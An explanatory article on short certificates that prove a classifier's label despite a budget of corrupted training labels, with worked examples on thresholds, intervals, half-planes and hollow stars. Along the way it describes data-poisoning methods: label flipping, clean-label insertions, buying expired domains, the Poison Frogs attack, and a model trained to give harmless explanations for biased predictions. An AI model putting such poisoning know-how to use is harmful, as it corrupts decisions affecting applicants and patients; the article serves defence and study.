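# Short certificates for predictions learned from partly corrupted training data

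## Learning from labelled examples that may have been tampered with

In supervised learning, a program uses past cases with known outcomes to learn a rule for labelling new ones. Banks use such rules to decide on loans, hospitals to choose treatments, and e-mail services to filter spam. The rule depends on the records of past cases, and some of these may be wrong, either by accident or because someone tampered with them.

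A bank, for example, might have 10,000 records of past loans, each listing a few facts about the borrower and whether the loan was repaid. A program trained on these records predicts that a new applicant will not repay, so the bank turns her down. She wants to know whether the prediction is right. The bank could cite the program's accuracy, say 99% on earlier cases, but that figure describes applicants in general rather than her case. It could also hand over all 10,000 records, but she has no way of checking them, and the bank would probably concede that a few dozen contain errors. The problem is to find something the bank could show her that would settle whether the prediction is right even though some records are wrong.

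In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) start from a similar problem in a hospital, where a program trained on a large dataset recommends a treatment and the patient's doctor asks why. Much of the research on explaining predictions, they write, has relied on decision trees or on identifying the facts about a case that mattered most. These methods help the doctor follow how the program reached its answer, but they do not establish that the answer is correct. If somebody has tampered with the data, the program can reach a wrong answer through steps that are easy to follow.

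### The basic terms

The program learns from a set of records called the training set. Each record has a point, which is the facts about the case written as numbers, and a label, which here is +1 (repaid) or −1 (did not repay). The new applicant's point is called the test point, x. A classifier is a function that gives every possible point a label, and a learner is a procedure that uses the training set to pick a classifier.

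A classifier makes a mistake on a record when its label for the point differs from the label on file, even if the label on file is wrong. A classifier that labels every borrower correctly therefore still makes a mistake on each record that a clerk mislabelled.

Learners usually work with a limited set of classifiers, called the hypothesis class H. One example is the class of thresholds, where each point is a single number, such as a credit score from 0 to 100. Each classifier has a cut-off and labels scores at or above it +1 and lower scores −1. Another example is the class of half-planes, where each point is a pair of numbers, such as a borrower's income and debt, and can be plotted on a plane. Each classifier divides the plane with a straight line and labels points on one side +1 and points on the other −1. With more than two numbers per borrower, the same construction gives half-spaces,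 or linear classifiers.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is a standard measure of how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives +1 to the lower of two scores and −1 to the higher. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points in the plane in all sixteen.

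The true rule, h*, is the classifier that gives every point its correct label. Most of the theory assumes that h* belongs to H. For the bank, this would mean that some unknown cut-off separates everyone who repays from everyone who does not, which is a strong assumption about lending. A training set is realizable when some classifier in H makes no mistakes on it. If h* is in H and every label is right, the training set is realizable, since h* makes no mistakes on it. But a realizable training set can still contain wrong labels.

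### How records go wrong

A training set of six records is enough to show this. Suppose the bank's records have the label −1 at scores 20, 30 and 40 and the label +1 at 60, 70 and 80, and the true cut-off is 50. The learner puts its cut-off halfway between the highest −1 and the lowest +1, which is also 50, so it correctly gives +1 to an applicant with a score of 53. The table gives the result of four different changes, each to a single record.

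| Change to the training set | Learner's cut-off | Label for score 53 | Mistakes of the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | +1 (correct) | 0 |
| The label at 60 becomes −1 | 65 | −1 (wrong) | 1 |
| A new record appears at 57 with the false label −1 | 58.5 | −1 (wrong) | 1 |
| A new record appears at 49 with the correct label −1 | 54.5 | −1 (wrong) | 0 |
| The record at 60 disappears | 55 | −1 (wrong) | 0 |

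Each of these altered training sets is realizable. The learner finds a cut-off that makes no mistakes on it, and nobody could detect the change from the data alone.

A wrong label has the same effect whether someone put it there by mistake or on purpose. Blum and colleagues treat honest errors as inevitable and name noisy measurements and human error among the causes. The deliberate version is called label flipping, in which an attacker changes labels and leaves the rest of each record alone. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), this benefits the attacker because it introduces no visible artefacts into the data. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that labels are easier to corrupt than the other entries in a record, because label errors are common anyway, especially where the labels come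 from outside sources.

Some attackers cannot edit existing records but can add new ones. If they also control the labels, they can insert false examples, like the record at 57. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such insertions as label flipping, although they change no existing label. The distinction matters because a flip destroys a piece of the honest evidence, while an insertion leaves all of it in place.

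Everything about the record at 49 is true. It misleads only because the learner had to guess where between 40 and 60 the cut-off lay, and the new record shifted the guess. Attacks with correctly labelled examples are called clean-label attacks, and they suit situations in which someone other than the attacker does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus software then labels it. It also lists a real incident of this general kind, in which people submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal service, causing it to misclassify that family. Data from the open web can be attacked in the same way. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, cites earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying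 expired internet domains to which the dataset still pointed.

Finally, an attacker can delete training examples. This adds no false data, but the missing evidence can change the learner's prediction. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines separate classes of attacker for flipping labels, adding examples and removing examples, and a more powerful attacker who may replace examples with anything.

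### Attacks on one chosen test point

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, by any of these means. An untargeted attack aims to raise the classifier's overall error rate. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because it is meant to make the model useless to its owner, while other authors call it an indiscriminate attack. A targeted attack aims to control the label the classifier predicts for one or a few chosen test points. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) mentions a loan applicant who alters the bank's training set so that his own application is approved, and a marketing campaign that wants a language model trained on shopping forums to associate one product with happy customers.

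*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) sets out the usual formal model. A training set and a target point are drawn at random from the same distribution. The attacker sees both and alters up to a fixed share of the training set, and the learner then has to label the target using the altered set. The attacker can therefore aim all its changes at one point, and can make different changes for a different point. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that the learner does not know which point is the target, so it has to guard against an attack on practically every point.

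A bank would often notice an untargeted attack, because such attacks cause a large drop in accuracy and, in NIST's judgement, routine monitoring usually detects that. A targeted attack can leave accuracy almost unchanged, as an example with half-planes shows. Suppose 10,000 borrowers are spaced evenly around a circle and all of them repaid, so the true rule puts the whole circle on the +1 side of its line. An attacker picks a target between two neighbouring borrowers and flips the labels of those two. Any half-plane that makes no mistakes on the altered data must now cut off a short arc containing both neighbours and the target between them. A learner that fits the altered data perfectly will therefore always misclassify the target. Its error over the whole circle is at most 0.03%, because the arc cannot reach past the next borrower on either side, so the bank would correctly measure an accuracy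 of at least 99.97% even though the target is misclassified. The attacker could have done the same to anyone on the circle.

A more cautious learner would ignore two stray labels, which helps, but how much depends on the kind of attack. Gao and colleagues compare untargeted and targeted attacks that corrupt a fixed share of the data, b records out of m. Earlier work gave a learner whose error under untargeted corruption is of the order of b/m, so learning is still practical when one record in a thousand is corrupted. Targeted corruption can be much worse. For half-spaces, they prove that on an unfavourable data distribution, any learner that would become arbitrarily accurate on clean data can be wrong on almost every target.

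That negative result applies to learners meant to reach zero error in the long run. Hanneke and colleagues later worked out the lowest error a learner can guarantee under targeted attack when some error is allowed. In the realizable case, it is the corrupted share of the data multiplied by the VC dimension of the class, up to a constant factor.

The extra factor arises because a targeted attacker can concentrate every label flip on a chosen victim, and richer classes offer more places to do so. Suppose the bank has 20 branches, each with 500 records and its own cut-off, which makes a class of VC dimension 20. An untargeted attacker with ten label flips can push about ten records' worth of applicants onto the wrong side of a cut-off, or 0.1% of the total. A targeted attacker can put the same ten flips into the branch where the victim applied. Since the victim could be at any branch, the ten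 positions just above the cut-off are exposed in every branch, or 2% of all applicants.

These are worst-case results about idealised learners, but experiments on neural networks have also shown that average accuracy can stay high while one chosen point is misclassified. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) retrained the last layer of an image-recognition network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. They then added a single poisoned picture to the training data. If the target was a fish in the test set, for example, the poisoned picture looked like a dog to a human and was labelled "dog", but it had been altered slightly so that the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the fish. Learning to classify the poisoned picture as a dog led the network to classify the fish as a dog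 too. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 test pictures, each targeted in turn. Overall accuracy, which had been 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst.

The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The retrained layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it was bound to fit the poisoned one exactly. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success should not be expected in general. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, they needed about 50 poisoned pictures per target and succeeded up to 60% of the time. That is still a serious risk for the owner of the target picture, and the accuracy figure would not have revealed it.

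### The corruption budget

If an attacker can rewrite every label, the training set contains no information about the true rule, so any guarantee must assume a limit on tampering. This limit is the corruption budget b, the largest number of wrong training labels that the guarantee tolerates.

The budget b is a count of records. Blum and colleagues also use a count, while both Balcan and colleagues and Hanneke and colleagues use a share of the training set, usually written η. The count b is η times the number of records, but the two can give very different impressions of the same corruption. An attacker who buys some expired domains might control only 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images, but that is 40,000 images. A bank that tolerates 50 wrong labels among 10,000 records and later collects 90,000 more lowers its tolerated share from 0.5% to 0.05% unless it also raises b.

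The budget b covers both accidental and deliberate errors. If clerks mislabelled 30 loans and a fraudster flipped the labels of 20 others, b has to be at least 50, but nobody needs to know which 50 they are. The bank can't determine b from its data alone. In the six-record example, a threshold fits the training set perfectly even though the label at 60 was flipped, so an auditor who took the perfect fit as a sign of clean data would have set b to zero. The bank must instead assume a value for b, based on what it knows about its clerks and its security.

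The true rule h* makes exactly one mistake on the training set for each wrong label. Deletions and correctly labelled insertions add no mistakes, as the last column of the table shows. So if at most b labels are wrong and h* belongs to H, then h* is one of the classifiers in H that make at most b mistakes on the training set. The bank cannot tell which one, but it can check what label each of them gives the applicant.

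## What a certificate is and why it proves the label

If all the classifiers in H that make at most b mistakes on the records give the applicant the same label, the bank does not need to know which of them is the true rule. A small part of the 10,000 records might be enough to prove that these classifiers agree, and the bank could then show the applicant only that part. Blum and colleagues call such a part a certificate.

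### The definition

Take a list S′ of labelled records (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and let M(h) be the number of mistakes that a classifier h makes on it, meaning the number of records with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. The list is a certificate that the test point x has the label y if it meets two conditions:

1. Some classifier h in H has M(h) ≤ b.
2. Every classifier h in H with M(h) ≤ b gives h(x) = y.

Blum and colleagues call a list that meets the first condition b-robustly realizable, which for b = 0 is ordinary realizability. When the second condition holds, they say the pair (x, y) lies in the list's b-robust agreement region, or agreement region for short. They define S′ as a sequence rather than a set, so two borrowers with the same score and the same outcome count as two records.

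The second condition is easier to use in its contrapositive form, which says that every classifier in H that gives x the other label makes at least b + 1 mistakes on S′. To check this condition for a supposed certificate for −1, we need to count the mistakes of only the classifiers that label x as +1.

Blum and colleagues start from a training set that meets both conditions, so the full set is already a certificate, though it may contain 10,000 records. They then look for the smallest subset that still meets both. A certificate is minimal if removing any one record leaves a list that is not a certificate.

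### The proof

Suppose S′ is a certificate that x has the label y. The proof that y is correct has two premises:

1. The true rule h* belongs to H.
2. At most b of the labels in S′ are wrong.

The true rule h* makes one mistake for each wrong label, so M(h*) ≤ b by the second premise. By the first premise, h* is in H. The second condition of the definition therefore applies to h*, which gives h*(x) = y. Since h*(x) is the correct label of x, the certified label y is correct.

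Both premises are open to doubt, but if they hold, the conclusion must be true. The proof uses no probabilities, and x does not have to resemble the training data or come from the same population.

Blum and colleagues state the second premise for the whole training set, but the argument only needs it for the records in S′. The bank can pick whichever records suit its case, because if at most 50 of its 10,000 labels are wrong, at most 50 are wrong in any selection from them. The budget b stays the same however short the certificate is, so it has to be a number of records rather than a share. An error rate of 0.5% in the full data does not carry over to a selection of 60 records, because all 50 wrong labels could be among those 60.

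The proof also does not depend on the learning algorithm. The certificate is equally valid whether the bank trained a neural network that lies far outside H or left the decision to a loan officer. If the two premises hold and the records contain a certificate for −1, then a network that predicts +1 is wrong.

The proof holds no matter who corrupted the labels or whether they were targeting this applicant. An attacker may know x, the whole training set, H and b before choosing which labels to flip. Deleting records or adding correctly labelled ones creates no wrong labels, so neither can lead to a certificate for a wrong label.

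### Certificates for thresholds

Suppose b = 2, and the bank has records with the label +1 at scores 41, 44 and 47. Any threshold that gives −1 to an applicant with a score of 53 has its cut-off above 53, so it also gives −1 to these three borrowers and makes three mistakes, one more than the budget allows. A cut-off at 40 makes no mistakes, so the first condition holds too, and the three records certify the label +1. If the record at 41 were missing, a cut-off at 60 would make only two mistakes, and the two remaining records would not certify any label.

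In general, b + 1 records with the label +1 at or below x certify that x has the label +1, but b such records alone are not enough. For the label −1, the records must lie at or above x. If the bank in the opening example judged by credit score alone and set b at 50, it could show the rejected applicant 51 borrowers with scores at least as high as hers who failed to repay. She could check their scores against her own by reading down a list. To maintain that she would repay, she would have to believe that all 51 records are wrong or that repayment does not follow a cut-off.

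In the six-record example from the previous section, each of the four alterations made the learner give the label −1 to an applicant with a score of 53, whose correct label is +1. With b = 1, the bank could not have certified any of these wrong predictions. The true cut-off of 50 makes at most one mistake on each altered set, so it is always among the classifiers within the budget, and it gives her +1. With b = 0, the bank could have certified two of them, because a single false record at 60 or at 57 rules out every cut-off at or below 53. The proof does not apply in those two cases because its second premise is false.

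The bank could not have certified her correct label even from the untouched records. No record lies between 40 and 60, so a cut-off at 55 fits the data as well as one at 50. Many test points have no certificate, and an attacker can remove certificates from others. For example, an applicant with a score of 75 has two +1 records below her, at 60 and 70, which is enough for b = 1. If an attacker flips the label at 60, only the +1 record at 70 remains, and she loses her certificate. Balcan and colleagues describe the same limit for their own guarantee. An attacker within the budget cannot make the learner confident of a wrong label, but can target a chosen point and remove the learner's confidence there.

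A certificate can include a label that is visibly wrong. Suppose b = 1 and the records are +1 at 40, +1 at 60 and −1 at 65. No threshold fits all three, so if the true rule is a threshold, at least one label is false. The table lists the mistakes for every possible cut-off.

| Cut-off | Label for score 53 | Records it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or lower | +1 | 65 |
| Above 40, up to 53 | +1 | 40 and 65 |
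| Above 53, up to 60 | −1 | 40 and 65 |
| Above 60, up to 65 | −1 | 40, 60 and 65 |
| Above 65 | −1 | 40 and 60 |

Only cut-offs at 40 or lower stay within the budget, and they all give 53 the label +1. The three records are therefore a certificate, although only one of them is a +1 record below 53. The record at 65 helps because it accounts for the one permitted error, so the labels at 40 and 60 must be right.

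### Intervals and repeated records

Suppose a hospital classes a blood reading as normal (+1) if it lies between a lower and an upper limit, and as abnormal (−1) otherwise. The hospital does not know the limits, so H contains every interval. Its records show normal readings at 3.8, 4.0, 4.5 and 4.7, and a new patient has a reading of 4.2. An interval that leaves out 4.2 lies entirely below it or entirely above it. Either way it misses the two normal readings on the other side, but b = 1 allows only one mistake. The four records therefore certify that 4.2 is normal.

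Normal readings on only one side would not be enough, however many there were, because an interval could contain all of them and still end just short of 4.2. For a budget of b, this kind of certificate needs b + 1 normal readings on each side, or 2b + 2 in total.

Certifying an abnormal reading takes both normal and abnormal records. Suppose another patient has a reading of 5.6, and the records include abnormal readings at 5.2 and 5.4. These two don't prove that 5.6 is abnormal, since an interval from 5.55 to 5.65 would contain 5.6 and neither of the records. But with normal readings at 4.5 and 4.7 added, any interval that contains 5.6 makes at least two mistakes. If it extends down to 5.2, it contains both abnormal readings, and if it stops short of 5.2, it misses both normal ones. So with b = 1, the four records certify that 5.6 is abnormal.

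Sometimes the training data contains the test point itself, as when a spam filter classifies a message that users have already reported many times. If b + 1 records of the same message all carry the label "spam", every classifier that lets the message through makes b + 1 mistakes on them. Blum and colleagues point out that 2b + 1 copies always supply such a certificate. If b = 10 and there are 21 copies, at most ten have wrong labels, so at least eleven have the right one.

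This certificate works for every hypothesis class because it relies only on a classifier giving identical messages the same label. The other examples needed a restriction on H to connect one case with another. The bank can use a repayment by someone with a score of 47 to predict the outcome for a score of 53 only because H consists of thresholds. If H contained every possible function, the labels of other points would not constrain the label of x, so a certificate would have to include records of x itself.

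### The least possible size

A certificate needs at least b + 1 records unless every classifier in H gives x the same label. A classifier can make at most b mistakes on a list of b or fewer records, so every classifier in H is within the budget on such a list. The list can therefore prove the label only if all of H agrees on x, and in that case the empty list is also a certificate. For the bank with a budget of 50, any certificate therefore has at least 51 records. Thresholds and copies can reach this minimum, while the interval certificates built from readings on both sides are twice as long. For half-planes, the length of the shortest certificate also depends on the geometry of the points.

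A minimal certificate is not always the smallest one. Suppose the hospital also has two records of normal readings at exactly 4.2. With b = 1, these two records alone certify the new patient's reading. The four records at 3.8, 4.0, 4.5 and 4.7 are still a minimal certificate, because removing any one of them leaves a single reading on one side. A search that discards unnecessary records one at a time could therefore stop at four when two would have been enough.

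### Why the first condition is there

The proof of the label uses the second condition of the definition but not the first. The first condition excludes guarantees that are only vacuously true.

Let b = 1, and suppose an applicant has a score of 53 and the bank shows the applicant four records: +1 at 20 and 30, and −1 at 60 and 70. The labels run the wrong way for a threshold, so every cut-off makes at least two mistakes. Since no threshold makes at most one mistake, it is vacuously true both that every such threshold gives 53 the label +1 and that every such threshold gives it the label −1. Without the first condition, the same four records would certify both labels.

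When the two premises hold, so does the first condition, because the true rule is itself a classifier in H with at most b mistakes. If a list fails the condition, then either the true rule is not in H or more than b of the labels are wrong. An applicant who is unsure about the premises can therefore use the condition to catch some cases where they are false. Passing it doesn't confirm them, since data with wrong labels may fit a threshold perfectly.

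### Adding records, removing records and conflicting certificates

A certificate still proves its label after more records are added to it. A classifier that makes b + 1 mistakes on the original list makes at least b + 1 on any longer list that contains it, whatever labels the new records carry. In the six-record example, the correctly labelled record at 49 misled the learner by shifting its cut-off, but it could not have weakened any certificate.

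The first condition can fail when records are added, because every classifier may make more than b mistakes on the longer list. By the argument above, one of the premises is then false for that list. If records are removed instead, the first condition still holds, because a classifier with at most b mistakes on a list has at most b on any part of it. However, the remaining records may no longer force the label.

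If part of the training set forces the label of x, the whole set forces it too. So if the whole set does not force the label, no part of it can be a certificate, and the bank can stop searching for one.

A training set cannot contain certificates for both labels of the same point x if some classifier in H makes at most b mistakes on the whole set. That classifier would also make at most b mistakes on each certificate, so it would have to give x both labels.

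The proviso matters because two conflicting certificates can each look sound on their own. With b = 1, records of +1 at 41 and 44 certify that an applicant with a score of 53 will repay, while records of −1 at 60 and 70 certify that she will not. Each pair fits some threshold without mistakes, but every threshold makes at least two mistakes on the four records together. If the bank held all four and showed her only the second pair, she would see a valid certificate with no sign of the conflict. An auditor with the full data could find the first pair and conclude that at least one of the bank's premises is false, though not which one.

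### Input features that fix a model's output

Research on explaining predictions already uses the word "certificate" for something else. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) take the term from complexity theory and apply it to a small set of features of x that together nearly determine a model's output. The set is a certificate with error ε if the output changes with probability at most ε when those features keep their values from x and the others vary at random.

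Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) had earlier studied rules of this kind in *Anchors*. They called a rule an anchor if the model's output stayed the same at least 95% of the time when the rule held. For a model trained on data from the loan website Lending Club, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less. The model almost always predicted that loans meeting this condition would turn out badly.

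*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a set of features such that every input that agrees with x on them receives the same output, without exception, and no smaller subset of those features has this property. This closely resembles the form of a minimal certificate, and again a minimal explanation need not be the smallest. *FAME* (2026), a paper on such explanations for neural networks, reserves the word "minimum" for those with the fewest features. Blanc and colleagues note that a model with d features can have one minimal explanation with a single feature and another with d − 1.

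A feature certificate supports a conclusion about the model because it fixes the model and varies the input. A certificate in the sense of Blum and colleagues instead fixes the input and varies the classifier over H. If the first premise holds, the true rule is one of those classifiers, so the conclusion applies to the correct label.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an anchor that accurately describes a program's behavior even though the program's answer is wrong. They showed the program a photograph of a dog and asked what floor was featured in the picture, and it answered "dog". The anchor was the word "What", because the program gave the same answer to many questions about this photograph that contained that word. Similarly, a model trained on poisoned loan records can have valid anchors for its wrong predictions.

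### Influential and similar training examples

Some other methods also point to training records. The best known are influence functions, which estimate how retraining the model without a given record would change a prediction. But an influential record may well be false. In the six-record example, the applicant with a score of 53 received the label −1 after the attacker inserted the false record at 57. That is the only single record whose removal restores the correct label, so a perfect measure of influence would rank it first. This ranking would help an investigator who already suspected the prediction, but it gives the applicant no reason to accept the prediction.

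Conversely, a certificate can consist of records that individually have no influence on the predicted label. In the original six records, those at 60 and 70 certify the label +1 for a score of 75 when b = 1. Removing either one moves the learner's cut-off to 55 at most, so the predicted label stays +1. A certificate has to hold despite b wrong labels, and the redundancy this requires tends to leave each record with little influence of its own.

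Influence also depends on how it is defined. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothing and ranked the training pictures by their exact effect on a prediction. The ranking changed when they measured the effect on a different aspect of the output, gave a picture more weight instead of removing it, or changed how the model adjusted afterwards. Whether a list of records is a certificate depends on H and b, but not on the training procedure.

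Another problem is that influence has to be approximated for large language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on GPT-2-type models. They removed all the sentences with a certain grammatical construction or fact from the training text, and compared models trained with and without those sentences to confirm where the knowledge came from. They then checked whether the influence scores pointed to those sentences. On average the highest-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

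A simpler method is to show the applicant the past cases most similar to hers, but this gives no protection if the attacker has corrupted those cases. In the previous section's example of borrowers spaced around a circle, the attacker flipped two labels, those of the two borrowers nearest to the target. Li and colleagues show that a common similarity score amounts to a measure of influence that ignores the training label, so flipping a label would not change the score. Even correctly labelled neighbours may not prove the label until the certificate includes more distant records with the opposite label, as in the example of the abnormal blood readings.

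### Cryptographic proofs of an explanation

A bank may also have reasons to give a false explanation, for example to hide discrimination. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would let a rejected applicant check that her explanation was computed honestly, without seeing the bank's model. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one set of model weights without disclosing them. For each applicant, it then supplies a prediction, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it establishes. The explanation comes from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the bank's model on inputs close to the applicant's and lists the features with the largest weights.

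For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, Yadav and colleagues needed at most about a minute and a half to generate a proof with standard LIME. Checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

Such a proof establishes that the bank ran the stated method on the model it had committed to, but not that the model is right. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent manipulation when the model itself is corrupt, for example when it has been trained to produce harmless explanations for biased predictions. If an attacker had poisoned the loan records before training, the bank could follow the protocol faithfully and prove that it had correctly explained a wrong decision. A certificate does not depend on the model, so the applicant need not trust the bank's computation, but she must accept that at most b of the labels she is shown are wrong.

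## How short a certificate can be

A certificate for a budget of b has at least b + 1 records, unless all hypotheses in H already agree on x. The number of extra records it needs depends on the hypothesis class and on where the records lie. The simplest case is b = 0, when every label in the certificate has to be right.

### Half-spaces with no wrong labels

Suppose the bank plots each borrower's income and debt in thousands of dollars. Borrowers at (20, 10), (60, 10) and (40, 40) repaid, and a new applicant is at (40, 20), inside the triangle with those three corners. The +1 side of a half-plane is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so if it contains the three corners, it contains the whole triangle. Every half-plane that fits the three records therefore gives the applicant the label +1, and the records are a certificate. Two of them would not be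 enough, because a line could separate the applicant from the side joining those two corners.

The bank may have thousands of borrowers who repaid. Their convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains them all, and in the plane it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. By the same argument, every half-plane that fits these records gives +1 to any applicant inside the hull. The hull may have dozens of corners, but three records are still enough, because lines from one corner to all the others divide the hull into triangles, and the applicant is in one of them.

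This is the planar case of Carathéodory's theorem. In d dimensions, any point in the convex hull of a set lies in the convex hull of at most d + 1 of the set's members. If x is a weighted average of more than d + 1 records, we can raise some weights and lower others without moving the average, until one weight reaches zero and we can drop that record. Repeating this leaves at most d + 1 records. A bank that knows 30 facts about each borrower thus needs at most 31 records, whether it holds 10,000 or ten million.

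An applicant outside the hull may have a certificate too. Suppose a borrower at (20, 40) failed to repay (−1), one at (40, 30) repaid (+1), and the applicant is at (60, 20). The borrower who repaid is halfway between the other two. If a half-plane fitted the record at (20, 40) and gave the applicant −1, its −1 side would contain the whole segment between them, including the borrower who repaid, so it would not fit that borrower's record. The two records therefore certify the prediction that she will repay.

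Blum and colleagues cover such cases with half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin. Such a classifier multiplies each number in a record by a weight and takes the sign of the sum. Reversing the sign of every number in the record reverses the sign of the sum, so a −1 record at p imposes the same condition as a +1 record at −p, leaving aside points exactly on the boundary. After each −1 record is reflected in this way, all the labels are +1, and the records force the label +1 on x exactly when x is a sum of non-negative multiples of them. By a version of Carathéodory's theorem for such sums, only d records are needed.

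Ordinary half-spaces reduce to this case if the bank appends the number 1 to every record, because the extra weight then moves the boundary away from the origin. Each record now has d + 1 numbers, so d + 1 records are enough for ordinary half-spaces, whatever mixture of labels those records carry.

### Why the VC dimension does not determine the length

Half-planes have VC dimension 3, and their certificates need at most three records. For half-spaces in d dimensions, both numbers are d + 1. VC dimension does not determine certificate length in general, although it determines much else in learning theory. Blum and colleagues give a simple class as a counterexample.

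Suppose a company has 500 laptops and knows exactly one is infected. H contains 500 classifiers, each of which gives +1 to a different laptop and −1 to all the others. Blum and colleagues call such classifiers singletons. The VC dimension of H is 1, because no classifier gives +1 to two laptops. But to prove a certain laptop is infected without scanning it, the company has to show clean scans of all 499 others. If any of those others has no scan, it could be the infected one instead. With n laptops, the certificate has n − 1 records.

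The VC dimension can also be much larger than the certificate. For the bank with 20 branches, each with its own cut-off, the class had VC dimension 20. But when b = 0, we can prove that an applicant will repay with a single record of a lower-scoring borrower at the same branch who repaid.

### Hollow stars

If all 500 laptops in the example are labelled −1, no classifier in H fits the list, because one laptop must be infected. But if any one record is removed, some classifier fits the rest. This property does determine the length of a certificate, and a list that has it is called a hollow star. The classifiers are the points of the star, each differing from the list in one label, and the centre is hollow because no classifier matches the whole list.

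For half-planes, the three corners of a triangle, each labeled +1, and a point inside it labeled −1 form a hollow star. For thresholds, the point 41 labeled +1 and the point 53 labeled −1 form one. The hollow star number s₀ is the size of the largest hollow star for the class. Blum and colleagues took it from earlier work, where it gives a lower bound on how much data a learner needs if it must choose its classifier from H.

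| Class | VC dimension | Hollow star number s₀ | Records needed in the worst case, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Thresholds at 20 separate branches | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Half-planes | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Half-spaces in d dimensions | d + 1 | d + 2 | d + 1 |
| Singletons on n points | 1 | n | n − 1 |

In each row, the certificate is one record shorter than the largest hollow star. Blum and colleagues prove that this always holds and extend the result to any budget b.

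The extension needs a b-robust hollow star. This is a list of labelled points in which a mistake on one special record counts b + 1 times and a mistake on any other record counts once. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Every classifier in H has a total of at least b + 1.
2. After the removal of any one record, the special one included, some classifier in H has a total of at most b.

The b-robust hollow star number s_b is the size of the largest such list, and b = 0 gives s₀ again. By the theorem, any training set that is a certificate for x contains a certificate with at most s_b − 1 records, and for some training set and test point, no certificate has fewer.

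For the upper limit, take the smallest certificate in the training set that x has the label y, and suppose it has k records. Add x itself with the wrong label −y, as the special record. The enlarged list is a b-robust hollow star, for these reasons:

- A classifier that gives x the label y is wrong on the special record, which costs b + 1.
- A classifier that gives x the label −y makes at least b + 1 mistakes on the certificate, by the definition of a certificate.
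- If the special record is removed, the certificate is left, and some classifier makes at most b mistakes on it.
- If one of the other k records is removed, the remaining k − 1 are no longer a certificate. So some classifier makes at most b mistakes on them and gives x the label −y, which makes it right on the special record.

The enlarged list has k + 1 records, and a b-robust hollow star has at most s_b records, so k is at most s_b − 1.

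The largest b-robust hollow star shows that the limit is tight. Its special record, whose label we call −y, serves as the test point. Some classifier makes at most b mistakes on the other s_b − 1 records. Any such classifier must be wrong on the special record, since otherwise its total would be at most b. It therefore gives the test point the label y, so the s_b − 1 records are a certificate for y. If any one of them is removed, then by the second condition some classifier has a total of at most b on the rest of the star, including the special record. That classifier must be right on the special record, since a mistake there would add b + 1 to its total, so it gives the test point the label −y. The remaining s_b − 2 records therefore don't force the label y, and neither does any subset of them.

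### What each wrong label adds

The theorem turns a question about certificates into one about s_b, which may be no easier to answer. Blum and colleagues prove a general lower bound:

s_b ≥ (b + 1)(s₀ − 1) + 1

The proof takes the largest ordinary hollow star, sets one record aside as the test point, and includes b + 1 copies of each of the others. Any classifier that mislabels the test point also misclassifies at least one of these other records, so it makes at least b + 1 mistakes. If one copy of a record is removed, some classifier mislabels the test point and is otherwise wrong only on the b remaining copies of that record, which keeps it within the budget. So all (b + 1)(s₀ − 1) records are necessary.

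If up to two scans of the 500 laptops could be wrong, the company might have to show three clean scans of each of the other 499, or 1,497 in all. This is the worst case for singletons. Removing any record from a minimal certificate lets some classifier give x the wrong label with only b mistakes. On the full certificate, that classifier makes b + 1 mistakes, one of them on the removed record, so we can assign the record to it. Each classifier receives at most b + 1 records, and at most n − 1 of the n classifiers give x the wrong label, so the certificate has at most (b + 1)(n − 1) records. The same argument works for any class of n classifiers.

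The bound is not exact for every class. For thresholds, it guarantees only that some certificates need b + 1 records, and the simplest ones do need that many. When b = 1, that is two records, but the previous section's certificate for a score of 53 (+1 at 40, +1 at 60 and −1 at 65) needs all three of its records, two of which form a contradictory pair.

With a larger budget, the bank may need b contradictory pairs and one record below the applicant, for a total of 2b + 1 records. For example, when b = 2, the certificate could contain records labelled +1 at 40, 55 and 60 and −1 at 65 and 70. A cut-off just above 53 is wrong about 40, 65 and 70, and one above 70 is wrong about 40, 55 and 60. Cut-offs in between make more errors. Visible errors in the data can thus make the shortest certificate nearly twice as long.

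### One wrong label in the plane

For half-planes with b = 1, the length of a certificate depends on how the records are arranged. The applicant at (40, 20) is inside the earlier triangle. If three more borrowers repaid, at (22, 11), (58, 11) and (40, 38), she is also inside the triangle they form. A half-plane that gives her −1 is wrong about at least one corner of each triangle. The triangles share no records, so it makes at least two mistakes, which is more than b, and the six records certify the label +1.

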